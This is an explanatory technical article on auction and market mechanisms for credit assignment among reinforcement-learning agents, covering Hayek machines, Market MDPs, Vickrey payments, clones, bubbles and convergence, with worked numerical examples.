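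The small rent that Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose lowers the cap on an owner's bids. At each step the owner's wealth w becomes (1 − ε)w, so the longer it keeps ownership, the less it can bid. Suppose an owner has 500, a rival offers 100, and the rent is 1% per step. The owner's wealth stays above the rival's bid for 160 steps, and it has to sell at the next one. An owner that started with 150 would have to sell after 41 steps, even if it had a much better reason to keep ownership.

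An owner also pays the rent when it keeps the world because it is the best agent to act next. The formula doesn't pass the rent to another agent, so the money leaves the economy, and the rent has to stay small. The rent in Qi and colleagues' economy would not solve the problem, because every agent pays it, including those that own nothing.

A group of agents can hold the world just as a stubborn owner can. If two agents keep selling it to each other, their payments cancel and the pair loses nothing. Qi and colleagues conclude that under such collusion, selection acts on the group's wealth rather than each member's. Bankruptcy removes a cartel only if every part that might survive loses money in its dealings with outsiders. Otherwise the cartel can persist, and may even become a monopoly.

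### Separate owners for separate goods

Single ownership keeps freeloaders from collecting reward, but it allows only one agent to act at a time and requires that agent to put a price on everything. An agent that knows how to smelt iron, for example, would have to buy the whole world before lighting a furnace, and every other agent would have to wait until it finished.

Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call this a deep market, because the world passes through a long sequence of owners. They propose a wide market, in which the state consists of separate goods, such as quantities of ore, and many agents own some of each. In every round, the agents report what they would pay for different bundles of goods. The market then sets prices at which the agents buy the entire stock and each gets the bundle it likes best at those prices. Buyers pay sellers. All the agents can then act at once, each on its own goods,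 and each collects the reward those goods produce. The new state is the sum of what they hold afterwards.

An agent in such a market needs to know much less. If one more unit of ore lets a smelter produce half a unit more steel, and steel sells for 9, the smelter can work out that the extra ore is worth 4.5 to it without knowing anything about the rest of the world. Repeating the calculation backwards, from the final consumers through each producer to the raw materials, gives the prices of all the goods. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that this is the same chain of multiplications as backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each parameter of a neural network affects its error.

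The design requires that an agent's action change only what that agent owns. If smoke from the smelter ruined a neighbour's crops, the smelter could again profit at the society's expense, and the definition of a wide market excludes such cases. The design also requires a reward that can be divided by owner. Blocks World doesn't meet this requirement, because its reward is for a complete copy and no single block earns any part of it. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh say it remains to be seen how standard reinforcement learning tasks could take this form. They also have no results yet on when a market of either kind converges or performs optimally, and they consider precise theory the most pressing need.

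Sudhir and Tran-Thanh leave two difficulties unsolved. The first is how to find the prices. A single auction only has to pick the highest bid, but with many goods, what an agent will pay for ore may depend on whether it can also get coal. Economists have models of markets like this, but computing their equilibrium is often intractable, so they assume a procedure that does it. Raising the price of whatever is in short supply and lowering the price of whatever is left over is known to work when the goods are substitutes. But the parts of a joint task are often complements, as when a correctly placed block is worth nothing without the blocks beneath it.

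The other difficulty is defining property when agents can't see the whole state. Agents bid on what they observe, but their actions change the actual state. Suppose a warehouse holds ten crates that look identical, two of which contain broken parts, and an agent buys four crates' worth of the stock. The sale doesn't settle whether the agent owns any of the broken parts, so it is unclear what its action should change or who should bear the loss. This problem doesn't arise with a single owner, because the buyer gets all ten crates.

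## When does it pay an agent to bid what acting is worth?

Baum's argument depends on agents bidding up to the full value of acting, but in the Hayek machine only competition from rival mutants makes them bid that much. Chang and colleagues looked for auction rules under which bidding that value is each agent's own best choice. They credit Baum with observing informally that an agent should bid the Q-value of its action. But they knew of no proof, for Baum's system or for those of Holland, Schmidhuber and Kwee, that agents adjusting their own bids would also maximise the society's reward.

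The closest result was Richard Sutton's 1988 convergence proof for temporal-difference learning, a method that moves the estimated value of each state towards the estimate for the next one. A bucket-brigade payment does something similar. Sutton's proof doesn't cover competition between agents, which is the difficult part because each agent's best bid may depend on the bids of others that are also learning.

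### Why first-price winners bid low

Economists use the term shading for bidding below one's valuation, as a first-price bidder has to do to make a profit. Garg writes the trade-off as a formula, in which v is the bidder's valuation and G(x) is the chance that a bid of x wins:

expected profit = (v − x) × G(x)

Suppose acting is worth v = 10 to an agent, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. A bid of 8 wins 80% of the time and earns 2 when it wins, so its expected profit is 1.6. A bid of 3 earns 7 when it wins, but it wins only 30% of the time, so its expected profit is 2.1. The best bid is 5, with an expected profit of 2.5. With no rival, every bid wins, so the best bid is the lowest the auction allows.

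Rivals shade their bids too, and how much they shade depends on how many of them there are. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the equilibrium for a standard case, in which n bidders draw their valuations independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each then bids

(n − 1)/n × v

so two bidders each offer half their valuation, and ten bidders each offer 90%. To check this, suppose that all of an agent's rivals follow the rule. The chance that a bid of x beats them is proportional to xⁿ⁻¹, and (v − x)xⁿ⁻¹ is largest when x is (n − 1)/n times v.

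In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) had agents learn how far to bid below their valuations. Each agent estimates its valuation v and bids ξv, where ξ is between 0 and 1, which leaves a profit of (1 − ξ)v if it wins. Under one of their learning rules, the agent lowers ξ after every win and raises it after every loss, in larger steps when its estimate of v is more uncertain. Its bid therefore hovers around the lowest amount that wins.

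If every bidder shades by the same fraction, the agent with the highest valuation still wins. The harm appears further back, because each winning bid is the previous agent's income. Suppose that both agents in Chain bid 90% of their valuations. The right-moving agent bids 0.72 at s₄ instead of 0.8, so its valuation at s₃ is 0.648 instead of 0.72. By s₀ its valuation has fallen to 0.344, compared with a Q-value of 0.525. Uniform shading acts as a second discount factor. The society behaves as though γ were 0.81 instead of 0.9, which makes it too short-sighted. (In Chain this is harmless, because going right is still the best move.)

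Sudhir and Tran-Thanh state that, at equilibrium, agents in their market have an incentive to bid the true value of the state. Their basic design is a first-price auction, so this claim can hold only approximately, and only where competition has removed most of the profit. Those agents don't calculate a best bid, so the result also depends on selecting the right bidders. Gemp and colleagues cite a separate analysis that found first-price markets of agents still achieve high welfare when competition is strong enough.

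### Why truthful bidding is dominant in a second-price auction

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest rival bid, B, regardless of its own bid. Apart from ties, an agent that bids more than B wins and gets v − B, and an agent that bids less loses and gets 0.

- If v is greater than B, winning is profitable. A bid of v wins.
- If v is less than B, winning would cost more than it is worth. A bid of v loses.
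- If v equals B, winning and losing are both worth 0.

So a bid of v always gets the better outcome, and the agent doesn't need to know B to make it.

Truthful bidding is weakly dominant: no other bid ever does better, and every other bid sometimes does worse. With a valuation of 10, a bid of 6 is a mistake whenever B falls between 6 and 10, and a bid of 15 is a mistake whenever B falls between 10 and 15. The truthful bid is the only one with this property if bids can take any value, but if bids come in steps, another bid may always do equally well. In an example from the textbook *Game Theory* (2015), bids go up in steps of $10 million and ties go to the rival, so a bidder with a valuation of $30 million gets the same result from bidding $30 million as from bidding $40 million, whatever the rival does.

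Bidding one's valuation is only weakly dominant, so an agent may not learn to do it from its profits alone. If the highest rival bid is always 7, an agent with a valuation of 10 earns 3 whether it bids 8, 10 or 50. It can learn to bid more than 7, but it can't learn to bid 10 unless the rival bids vary.

If the runner-up bids truthfully, the winner pays what the runner-up could have made by acting, so the winner's profit is the amount by which it beats the next-best agent. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes a broader family of auctions, known as VCG after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, in which each agent pays for the harm it does to all the others. Suppose two goods are for sale. One bidder values the first good at 6, another values the second good at 5, and a third values the pair at 9 but either good alone at nothing. The first two bidders should get the goods, because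 11 is more than 9. The second bidder's presence reduces the total value the others get from 9 to 6, so it pays 3 and keeps a profit of 2. VCG auctions can handle goods that are worth something only together, which are a problem for wide markets, but the auctioneer has to work out the best allocation again with each winner left out.

### When every agent bids its Q-value

Proposition 5.1 of Chang and colleagues formalizes Baum's observation that if every agent bids the Q-value of its own action, the best action always wins and the society follows the best policy. The proposition holds for any auction in which the highest bidder wins, whatever the winner pays, but it does not show that bidding the Q-value is in an agent's own interest.

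Theorem 5.2 shows that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in an idealised case, where the designer pays each winner the Q-value of its action and charges it the second-highest bid. Each agent's valuation is then its action's Q-value, so it bids that amount, and by Proposition 5.1 the society follows the best policy. At s₃ in Chain, the right-moving agent would bid 0.72 and the left-moving agent 0.583. The left-moving agent could win only by paying 0.72 for an action worth 0.583.

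But a designer who could make these payments would already know every Q-value, and could pick the best action without an auction. Still, the theorem narrows the problem to making each agent's valuation equal its Q-value without anybody having to know that Q-value.

### Letting the next auction set the valuation

Chang and colleagues do this through resale, in what they call a Market MDP. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal name for a task like Chain, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.) A losing agent gets 0, and the winner's payoff is

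r(s, i) + γ × (highest bid at s′) − (highest rival bid at s)

The first two terms are the valuation from the Chain example, and the last is the second price. The seller's income is the highest bid in the next auction, even though the next winner pays only the second-highest.

Garg mentions the revenue equivalence principle, by which first-price and second-price auctions bring in the same amount on average under standard assumptions. With two bidders and uniform valuations between 0 and 1, the higher valuation averages 2/3 and the lower one averages 1/3. A first-price winner pays half its valuation, so it pays 1/3 on average. A second-price winner pays the other bidder's valuation, which also averages 1/3. If sellers received only what buyers paid, truthful bidding would therefore send no more value back up the chain, on average, than shaded bidding does. A Market MDP instead gives the seller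 the whole winning bid. This breaks conservation of money unless the two highest bids are equal, and clones are meant to make them equal.

A two-step task without discounting is enough to show how the bids are related. Agents A and B compete at the start, and agents C and D compete in whichever state comes next.

| State | Agent | Reward | Leads to | Truthful bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 0 | State 1 | 10 |
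| Start | B | 3 | State 2 | 7 |
| State 1 | C | 10 | End | 10 |
| State 1 | D | 2 | End | 2 |
| State 2 | C | 4 | End | 4 |
| State 2 | D | 1 | End | 1 |

The bids have to be worked out backwards. An agent that acts in state 1 or 2 has nothing to sell afterwards, so its valuation is just its reward. At the start, A earns nothing by acting but can sell state 1 for 10, so its valuation is 10. B earns 3 and can sell state 2 for 4, so its valuation is 7. A wins the first auction, C wins the second, and the society earns 10. The other routes would earn 7 (B then C), 4 (B then D) and 2 (A then D). If only immediate rewards counted, B would have gone first.

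Shading can reverse this result. If every agent bids a fraction ξ of its valuation, state 1 sells for 10ξ and state 2 for 4ξ. A's valuation is then 10ξ and B's is 3 + 4ξ, so A wins only if ξ is more than one half. Uneven shading can be worse. If C knows how little D can earn, it needs to bid only just over 2 in state 1 and just over 1 in state 2. A's valuation falls to about 2 and B's to about 4, so B wins and the society earns 7.

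### From a dominant strategy to a Nash equilibrium

A's bid of 10 is right only if C bids 10 in state 1. Suppose C is still learning and bids 3. If A bids 10, it wins, pays B's bid of 7 and sells state 1 for 3, a loss of 4. It would have done better to bid 3 and lose the auction. If C mistakenly bids 12 and B bids 11, A should bid more than 11. A should still bid its valuation, but that valuation now depends on later bidders. No single bid is best for A whatever the other agents do, so bidding the Q-value is no longer a dominant strategy.

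Chang and colleagues therefore prove a weaker result in Proposition 5.3, which is that bidding Q-values is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that every other agent, in every state, bids its Q-value. If agent i wins in state s, its reward and resale income come to

r(s, i) + γ × (highest Q-value at s′)

on average. By the Bellman equation, this is Q(s, i). The auction is second-price, so the agent's best bid is its valuation, which is its Q-value. The same reasoning applies to every other agent, so none of them can gain by departing alone. In the two-step task, B could beat A only by bidding more than 10, and it would then pay 10 for something worth 7.

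In an online summary, Chang and colleagues say their final design has a dominant strategy equilibrium, but their theorem about it establishes only a Nash equilibrium. The difference matters because a society can have other Nash equilibria, some of them bad.

A stronger result holds for finite-horizon tasks, which have a fixed last step, and the proof repeatedly deletes weakly dominated strategies. There is no resale in states 1 and 2, so each agent's truthful bid weakly dominates all its other bids, which can be deleted. C is then certain to bid 10 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, which fixes A's valuation at 10 and B's at 7. Truthful bidding is now dominant at the start as well, so every other bid there can also be deleted. In a longer task, the same argument is repeated backwards through each earlier auction until the only strategies left are those in which every agent bids its Q-value. This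 also eliminates the odd equilibrium in which bids of 100 and 0 let the agent with the lower valuation win, because both bids are weakly dominated.

The 20-step limit makes Chain a finite-horizon task. At s₃ with one step remaining, neither agent can reach the goal, so both should bid 0. An agent that sees only its position can't tell whether it has one step left or many, so the uniqueness result applies exactly only if the state includes the number of steps remaining.

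### What the proofs assume about the agents

Each payoff in these proofs comes from a single auction. Gemp and colleagues call agents that maximise such a payoff myopic, and they treat myopia as one of the two properties that Chang and colleagues' result relies on. The assumption is reasonable for the programs Chang and colleagues train, because training adjusts each bidding rule to raise its profit from the current auction and ignores later profits. Chang and colleagues note that if the auctions could not be treated separately, one would have to analyse the whole society as a repeated game.

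A far-sighted agent may gain by bidding untruthfully. Suppose the owner of the world would make 5 by keeping it, a rival would make 8, and the seller receives whatever the buyer pays. The world sells for 5 if the owner bids 5, but for 7.90 if the owner bids 7.90. A myopic owner won't try this, because it counts only what it would gain by winning the present auction and ignores its income as the seller. Baum and Durdanovic's owner is also both buyer and seller, so it pays itself and can outbid everyone for free.

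A far-sighted agent would also care who wins when it loses. If C could bid at the start, for example, it might prefer A to win, because C has a bigger advantage over D in state 1 than in state 2. *The Declining Price Anomaly is not Universal in Multi-Buyer Sequential Auctions* (2019) proves that such preferences can make the deletion argument fail. In some second-price auctions with interdependent valuations, repeated deletion leaves no strategies if a higher bid is allowed to dominate a lower one. A Market MDP avoids this problem by giving every loser 0, whoever wins.

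Agents also have to bid without seeing one another's bids. *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (2022) gives a counterexample in which bidders take turns and see the earlier bids. The first bidder values the item at 10, and the others bid 0 unless the first bids exactly 10, in which case they bid 9. A truthful bid then earns 1, while a bid of 11 earns 10. Bids are easy to hide within one auction, but agents that remember past auctions could similarly reward or punish each other's bids. The winner must also trust the auctioneer to report the second-highest bid correctly. This trust matters more when the agents belong to different companies than when they all run inside one computer.

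Even if no agent can gain alone, two agents may gain by colluding. If their valuations are 10 and 7, the second can agree to bid 0, which saves the first agent 7, and they can share the savings. Gemp and colleagues leave robustness to collusion for future work and list their system's reliance on myopic agents as a limitation.

The proofs also assume that an agent can afford its truthful bid. Suppose the two-step economy capped bids by wealth, as the Hayek machine does, and A had only 6. A would bid 6, B would win with 7, and the society would earn 7 instead of 10. Chang and colleagues' agents aren't limited by wealth, but their bidding networks can produce only bids between 0 and 1, so the researchers rescaled the rewards to keep returns in that range. If every action in a state has a negative Q-value, the best each agent can do is bid 0, and the auction can't distinguish the least bad action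 from the worst.

An agent has to know its valuation before it can bid it. If the outcome of its action is random, its valuation is an average, which it should bid to maximise its expected profit. But it has to learn this average from resale prices, which keep changing while the later bidders learn. The proofs identify an equilibrium but don't show that learning agents will reach it, and Chang and colleagues describe the learning dynamics of such societies as an open problem.

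## Does second-price payment create money, and do clones cure it?

In the two-step task, A sells state 1 for C's bid of 10, but C pays only D's bid of 2. The payment rule creates the other 8. To conserve money, either C has to pay its own bid, which gives it a reason to bid less than the state is worth to it, or A has to accept 2 for a state that is worth 10.

### Three payment rules

Chang and colleagues compare three rules. Here, top(s) is the highest bid in state s, second(s) is the second-highest, and r is the reward the winner collects.

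| Rule | Winner's payoff | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket-brigade | r + γ top(s′) − top(s) | Truthful bidding |
| Vickrey | r + γ top(s′) − second(s) | Conservation of money |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | r + γ second(s′) − second(s) | Correct valuations |

The Hayek machine uses the bucket-brigade rule, and a Market MDP uses the Vickrey rule. In the credit-conserving version, the seller receives what the buyer pays.

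The amount of new money under the Vickrey rule is easy to calculate. With γ = 1,

total profit = total reward − first payment + the gaps between the two highest bids in all later auctions

In the two-step task, A pays 7 and receives 10, a profit of 3. C pays 2 and collects a reward of 10, a profit of 8. Their combined profit is 11, although the environment paid out only 10 and A's payment of 7 left the economy.

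The credit-conserving rule removes the gaps but distorts the valuations. The Bellman equation values a state by its best available action, whereas the second-highest bid reflects the second-best agent. State 1 now sells for 2 and state 2 for 1, so A's valuation is 2 and B's is 3 + 1 = 4. B wins, and the society earns 7 instead of 10. Every agent bids its valuation honestly, but the valuations are no longer Q-values. The result is the same as in the first-price auction where C bid just enough to beat D.

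Sudhir and Tran-Thanh mention that a Vickrey auction could replace the first-price auction in their market, but they don't specify which bid the seller would receive. The market creates money if the seller receives the highest bid, and it can undervalue good positions if the seller receives the second-highest.

### How a bubble forms

Under the Vickrey rule, a winner can raise its bid without paying more. Suppose C bids 12 in state 2, where acting is worth only 4. It still pays D's bid of 1 and collects 4, for a profit of 3. But B can now sell state 2 for 12, which raises B's valuation to 15. B outbids A at the start, and the society again earns 7. This is a market bubble, in which bids stay above true worth because the bidder doesn't pay what it bids. A1198 also overbid in the Rush Hour solution, but it had to use its savings to cover the loss.

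Two agents can keep a bubble going without any reward. In Chain, with γ = 0.9, suppose the left-moving agent bids 0.95 at s₄ and the right-moving agent bids 0.95 at s₃. Each can then sell the state it reaches for 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. At s₄ the left-moving agent pays the other's truthful bid of 0.8 and makes 0.055. At s₃ the right-moving agent profits as long as its rival bids less than 0.855. The society then moves back and forth between s₃ and s₄, both agents make money on every trade, and neither collects the 0.8 at the end of the corridor. The right-moving agent could break the loop at s₄ only by paying 0.95 for a move worth 0.8.

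### Making the two highest bids equal

To remedy this, Chang and colleagues propose giving every agent at least one clone, a second agent that performs the same action and competes with it in the auction. If all agents bid their Q-values, an agent and its clone bid the same amount, so the two highest bids are equal. By Lemma 5.4, the winner at this equilibrium pays exactly the bid that the previous winner receives. Theorem 5.5 combines the lemma with the earlier equilibrium result to show that, in a cloned Vickrey society, every agent bidding its Q-value is a Nash equilibrium in which the winner's price equals its bid.

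In state 1, C and its clone both bid 10. The winner pays 10, and A receives 10. The credit-conserving rule now gives the right valuations too, since the second-highest bids are 10 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. A's valuation is 10, B's is 7, and the society earns 10.

When the two highest bids are equal, all three payoff formulas are identical, so a first-price auction has the same equilibrium in a cloned society. If C's clone bids 10, C can't win with a lower bid, so it gains nothing by shading its bid. The choice of payment rule matters when bids are wrong or random, and bids are usually both wrong and random during training.

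### Do agents learn their own values?

Chang and colleagues trained each bidding rule with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that makes high-reward choices more likely but limits how much each update can change the network. The network outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent draws its bid from that distribution. This randomness makes agents try different bids. In the small tasks described here, each network had one hidden layer of 16 units, and γ was 0.99.

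The first task, Market Bandit, tests whether agents learn to bid their valuations when there is no resale. It has a single state and four actions, with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. In each round, the researchers randomly left out some agents but kept at least two, so that weaker agents sometimes had a chance to win. They compared the cloned society with three societies without clones: one with second-price payment, one with first-price payment, and one in which winners kept the reward and paid nothing. Over three seeds (training runs with different random numbers), the cloned society's bids came closest to the four rewards, and it also chose the best actions.

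Without clones, the bids in the second-price society were more spread out. This makes sense because, when rivals bid truthfully, the agent with the 0.8 action never faces a bid above 0.6, so any bid above 0.6 earns it the same profit. The agent with the 0.4 action likewise earns the same from any bid between 0.2 and 0.6. A clone whose bids vary around 0.8 gives the top agent a reason to bid close to 0.8. If the agent bids 0.9, it sometimes wins at a price of 0.85 and loses money, and if it bids 0.7, it sometimes misses a chance to win at 0.75.

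Such inaccuracies do little harm in a task with one state, where the best agent can still win. They matter more when one agent's bid is another's income. Market Bandit also doesn't show how much of the advantage over first-price payment comes from the clones, because the first-price society had no clones.

### Bubbles and collapsing bids in Chain

Chain tests whether resale can pass the reward of 0.8 back along the corridor. Chang and colleagues ran all three payment rules with and without clones, using five seeds.

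| Rule | Bids without clones | Bids with clones |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket-brigade | Close to 0 | Rise towards the goal |
| Vickrey | Close to Q-values, with bubbles | Close to Q-values, with bubbles |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | Close to 0 | Rise towards the goal, closer to Q-values than under bucket-brigade |

None of the societies without clones found the best policy. The cloned society with the credit-conserving rule learned from the least experience.

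Without clones, bucket-brigade bids collapse because each agent tries to win as cheaply as possible, but prices under the credit-conserving rule collapse for a different reason. With only two agents, both bidding truthfully, the price at s₄ is at most the left-moving agent's bid, which is γ times the price at s₃. The price at s₃ is at most the right-moving agent's bid, which is γ times the price at s₄. Since γ is less than 1, each price would have to be lower than the other unless both are zero. The right-moving agent therefore pays nothing at s₄, and whichever agent brought the society there earns nothing. A clone of the right-moving agent would bid 0.8 at s₄ and restore the price.

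The Vickrey results fit the theory less well. Theorem 5.5 uses this payment rule, yet even with clones the left-moving agent sometimes outbid the right-moving one. The theorem describes clones that bid identical amounts, whereas these clones drew their bids at random. Suppose two clones each draw a bid uniformly between 0.7 and 0.9. The higher bid averages 0.833 and the lower 0.767, so the Vickrey rule creates about 0.067 in new money per sale before discounting. The credit-conserving rule pays the seller the lower bid, which somewhat undervalues the state but creates no money to support a bubble.

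Clones alone did not cure the problem in practice. The version that worked best combined clones with a change in what the seller receives, and Chang and colleagues used it in their larger experiments.

### A loop that pays 0.3

Without clones, the credit-conserving rule can also make a society repeat a mediocre action forever. Chang and colleagues built Duality to demonstrate this. It has two agents, which can be called Stay and Return after what they do in state s₁:

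- In s₁, Stay earns 0.3 and remains there.
- In s₁, Return earns 0.5 and moves the society to s₀.
- In s₀, Stay's action earns 0.5 and moves the society to s₁.
- In s₀, Return's action leads to a state with negative rewards and no way out.

The best policy is to alternate between s₀ and s₁, earning 0.5 per step. But Return should bid 0 in s₀, because winning there would leave it much worse off. The second-highest bid in s₀ is therefore 0, so an agent that moves the society to s₀ is paid nothing for doing so. In s₁, Return's valuation is only its immediate reward of 0.5. Stay can sell s₁ back to itself at Return's bid, so its valuation is 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.795. Stay wins every time, and the society earns 0.3 per step.

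A clone of Stay raises the second-highest bid in s₀ to what that state is really worth. If the society can alternate forever, either state is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. Return's action in s₁ then has a Q-value of 50, and Stay's has a Q-value of 0.3 + 0.99 × 50 = 49.8. (Chang and colleagues give the condition for alternating to be better as 0.3 < 0.5 + 0.5, which compares one step with two. The correct comparison is with the average of 0.5, and it leads to the same conclusion.)

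Over five seeds, the society with clones learned to bid more for Return's action in s₁ and earned a better return. But if the bids were scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the two Q-values would differ by only 0.004, so the wrong agent could easily win if bids are random.

### Profits that vanish and payments that shrink

At the equilibrium in Theorem 5.5, every winner pays exactly what acting is worth, so no agent makes a profit. Without clones, the Vickrey rule gives A a profit of 3 in the two-step task. This equals the society's loss if A were removed, since it would earn 7 instead of 10. If A has a clone, the society loses nothing when one of the two is removed, and neither makes a profit. An agent's profit therefore reflects how hard it is to replace rather than how good its action is.

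In a fully cloned economy at equilibrium, an agent that wins every auction would earn as much as one that never wins. This doesn't matter to the agents of Chang and colleagues, which have no wealth and can't go bankrupt. It would matter in a Hayek machine, where agents need profits to create children and wealth decides which agents survive. A newcomer with a better action could still profit for a while. If it could earn 12 in state 1, it would pay 10 and keep 2. But immediately cloning every newcomer would remove that profit too.

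Discounting causes a smaller problem. Lemma 5.4 equates the buyer's price with the bid that the seller receives, but the payoff formula multiplies the seller's income by γ. In Chain, with γ = 0.9, a buyer who pays 0.8 at s₄ gives the seller only 0.72. Over the four sales on the way to the goal, about 0.275 disappears. This loss equals the difference between the reward of 0.8 and the first bid of 0.525, so no agent has a profit left.

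One can treat γ as an allowance for receiving the money a step later, but in a running balance the discounted share would be gone. At the experiments' γ of 0.99, this loss is only 1% per sale, and unlike created money, it can't inflate a bubble. It also does little to offset the Vickrey rule, which still creates money whenever the highest bid exceeds the second-highest by more than about 1%.

### Can clones rule out bids of 100 and 0?

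Theorem 5.5 doesn't rule out bad equilibria. In the earlier example with valuations of 1 and 2, it is stable for the agent with the lower valuation to bid 100 and the other to bid 0, so the worse agent acts. Chang and colleagues expect clones to prevent such outcomes by adding competition, but whether they do depends on how the clones bid.

Suppose two agents have valuations of 1 and 2, each has a clone, and all four bid independently. One of the agents with a valuation of 1 bids 100, and the other three bid 0. The winner pays nothing and gains 1. Any other agent would have to pay 100 to win, so none of them has a reason to change its bid, and the bad equilibrium survives. The damage has no upper limit, because the equilibrium also holds if the better agents' valuation is 1,000 and the winning bid is higher than that.

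Auction theorists usually exclude these cases by assuming that nobody bids more than their valuation, a practice described in *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (2012). A designer can't easily impose this on a society of agents, because the agents are still trying to learn their valuations.

Even that assumption wouldn't be enough under the credit-conserving rule. Suppose that in state 1, C bids 10, its clone bids 0, and D and D's clone bid 2. C's clone could win only by paying 10 for something worth 10, so it has no reason to bid more, and the second-highest bid stays at 2. If C's clone also bids 0 in state 2, that state sells for 1. B then wins at the start, and the society earns 7. These bids are a Nash equilibrium even though every agent has a clone and nobody has overbid.

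If two clones share a bidding policy and both bid 100 for something worth 1, the winner pays 100 and loses 99, so training pushes their bids down. Their bids can't settle below their valuation either, because each clone could gain by bidding slightly more than the other. The winning pair must therefore bid exactly its valuation. If that is 1, an agent with a valuation of 2 can outbid the pair and make a profit of 1. So when each pair's bids are identical and non-random, the better agent wins in every equilibrium.

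This argument assumes that training scores each bid by the bidder's own payoff, as Chang and colleagues' algorithm does. If it scored bids by the pair's combined profit instead, the clones would in effect be one bidder that pays its own bid. C and its clone could then both profit by lowering their bids to just over 2, which would bring back the shading that second prices were meant to prevent.

Chang and colleagues used shared policies for clones in their main experiments. They also tried separate policies and found little difference in overall performance, so those runs don't seem to have often got stuck in the bad equilibria that separate policies allow.

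### Will learning agents get there?

Learning isn't guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* discusses theorems that rule out this guarantee when each player adjusts its strategy without using the others' payoffs. Learning can still converge in some games, and several groups have studied convergence in repeated auctions.

Results for second-price auctions are mixed. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) analysed two bidders that shift towards bids that would have been profitable in past auctions. In a simulation with fixed valuations of 1 and 0.5, the high-value bidder soon won every auction, but it paid about 0.27 on average instead of the 0.5 it would pay if the other bid its valuation. Once the high-value bidder always wins, the low-value bidder gets nothing whatever it bids, so it stops learning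 and keeps making low bids.

This outcome is fine for a single auction, because the right bidder wins. But in a society that uses the credit-conserving rule, the low price becomes the previous agent's income. If C and D learned like this in state 1, C would win but pay less than 2 on average, so A would be even more undervalued.

Under other conditions, a broad class of learners comes to bid truthfully with high probability. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) proves this for learners that start with a long enough period of random bidding and draw new valuations every round. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difference to whether the ranking of the bidders changes. When the same bidder is always strongest, the runner-up learns to bid truthfully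 in a second-price auction only if it learns strictly faster than the winner. An auctioneer can fix this by occasionally letting the weaker bidder win at random.

Randomly removing agents in Market Bandit probably helped in a similar way, since it gave weaker agents a real chance to win. Chang and colleagues describe no such removal in Chain or Duality, where that chance has to come from the randomness of the bids.

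Kolumbus and Nisan's second-price theorem doesn't cover clones, because clones have equal valuations. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) is the closest match. It simulated two bidders that both valued the item at 1 and used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of how well each possible bid pays. Across 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each, second-price bidders converged to the competitive outcome, in which both make the highest allowed bid below 1. First-price bids averaged 0.24. A first-price winner learns to beat its rival by as little as possible, which helps the pair drift back to low bids after one of them tries a higher one.

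This favours second prices for clones and fits the Chain results, where cloned bucket-brigade agents bid further from their Q-values. But the advantage depends on the learning algorithm. When Kolumbus and Nisan also simulated first-price auctions between two of their learners with equal valuations, the auctions did reach the competitive price, though very slowly. Neither study used PPO.

All of these studies also fix the valuations or draw them from a fixed distribution, but in a society, A's valuation changes whenever C changes its bid.

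More recent work leaves the same gap. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (2026) studies policies that repeatedly bid for control. It shows that an equilibrium exists when only the winner pays, because the number of possible actions is finite, but this does not imply that learners will reach one. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games* (2026) proves convergence for certain pricing games, but only when the players learn symmetrically. The case of independent learners remains open, and differences in their starting points, noise or learning rates are enough to cause difficulty. Clones that share a policy may be close to the symmetric case, but agents with different actions are not.

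The evidence that whole societies converge is therefore experimental. In a follow-up, *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) had each agent bid twice from the same network, so that the second bid served as a clone's. On training tasks that needed only two or three correct decisions, all ten runs appeared to settle within about five million steps of experience.

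## What have these systems learned to do?

The second-price societies have mostly learned tasks that need only a few decisions. Hayek3 learned much longer sequences in Blocks World, where its largest puzzles had templates of 200 blocks in three colours. There are about 10⁹⁵ such templates, too many to memorise solutions for, so it had to learn a method. A hand-written method can copy n blocks in k colours with 4n log₂ k grabs and drops, or about 1,270 for these puzzles. Baum and Durdanovic allowed Hayek3 10n log₂ k actions, about 3,170, before ending a puzzle without a reward.

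Hayek3 trained on puzzles of random size, up to a limit slightly above the largest size it was solving reliably. Within a few hundred thousand puzzles it could solve 100-block templates almost every time. In its best run it solved almost 90% of 200-block puzzles, after about a week of training on a 450 MHz Pentium II. Hundreds of agents acted in turn on each puzzle, making tens of moves each, and only the last one collected a reward. By contrast, classifier systems rarely sustain chains of more than a few agents.

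The cleaners remove wrong blocks from the copy, the stackers add correct ones, and a third type, the closers, declares the puzzle finished. Each of the roughly 1,000 stackers tries a different rearrangement, and usually at least one adds a correct block. The method fails when the next block lies under five or ten others and no stacker digs deep enough, which happens more often with more colours. With 10 or 20 colours, the population grew to as many as 3,000 agents, training ran more slowly, and Hayek3 learned to consistently solve puzzles of up to 50 blocks.

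### Learning to count correct blocks

In these runs, agents could call NumCorrect, the built-in count of correct blocks. This is a big hint, since a bid that rises with NumCorrect is already a good indication of how close the puzzle is to a solution.

Without NumCorrect, agents have to build the count from simpler instructions. A correct version compares the two stacks from the bottom up and continues while the colours match and the template hasn't run out. Hayek3 found a shorter version that doesn't check whether the template has run out, so it can count matching empty spaces as matching blocks. With this approximation, it solved puzzles of about 50 blocks.

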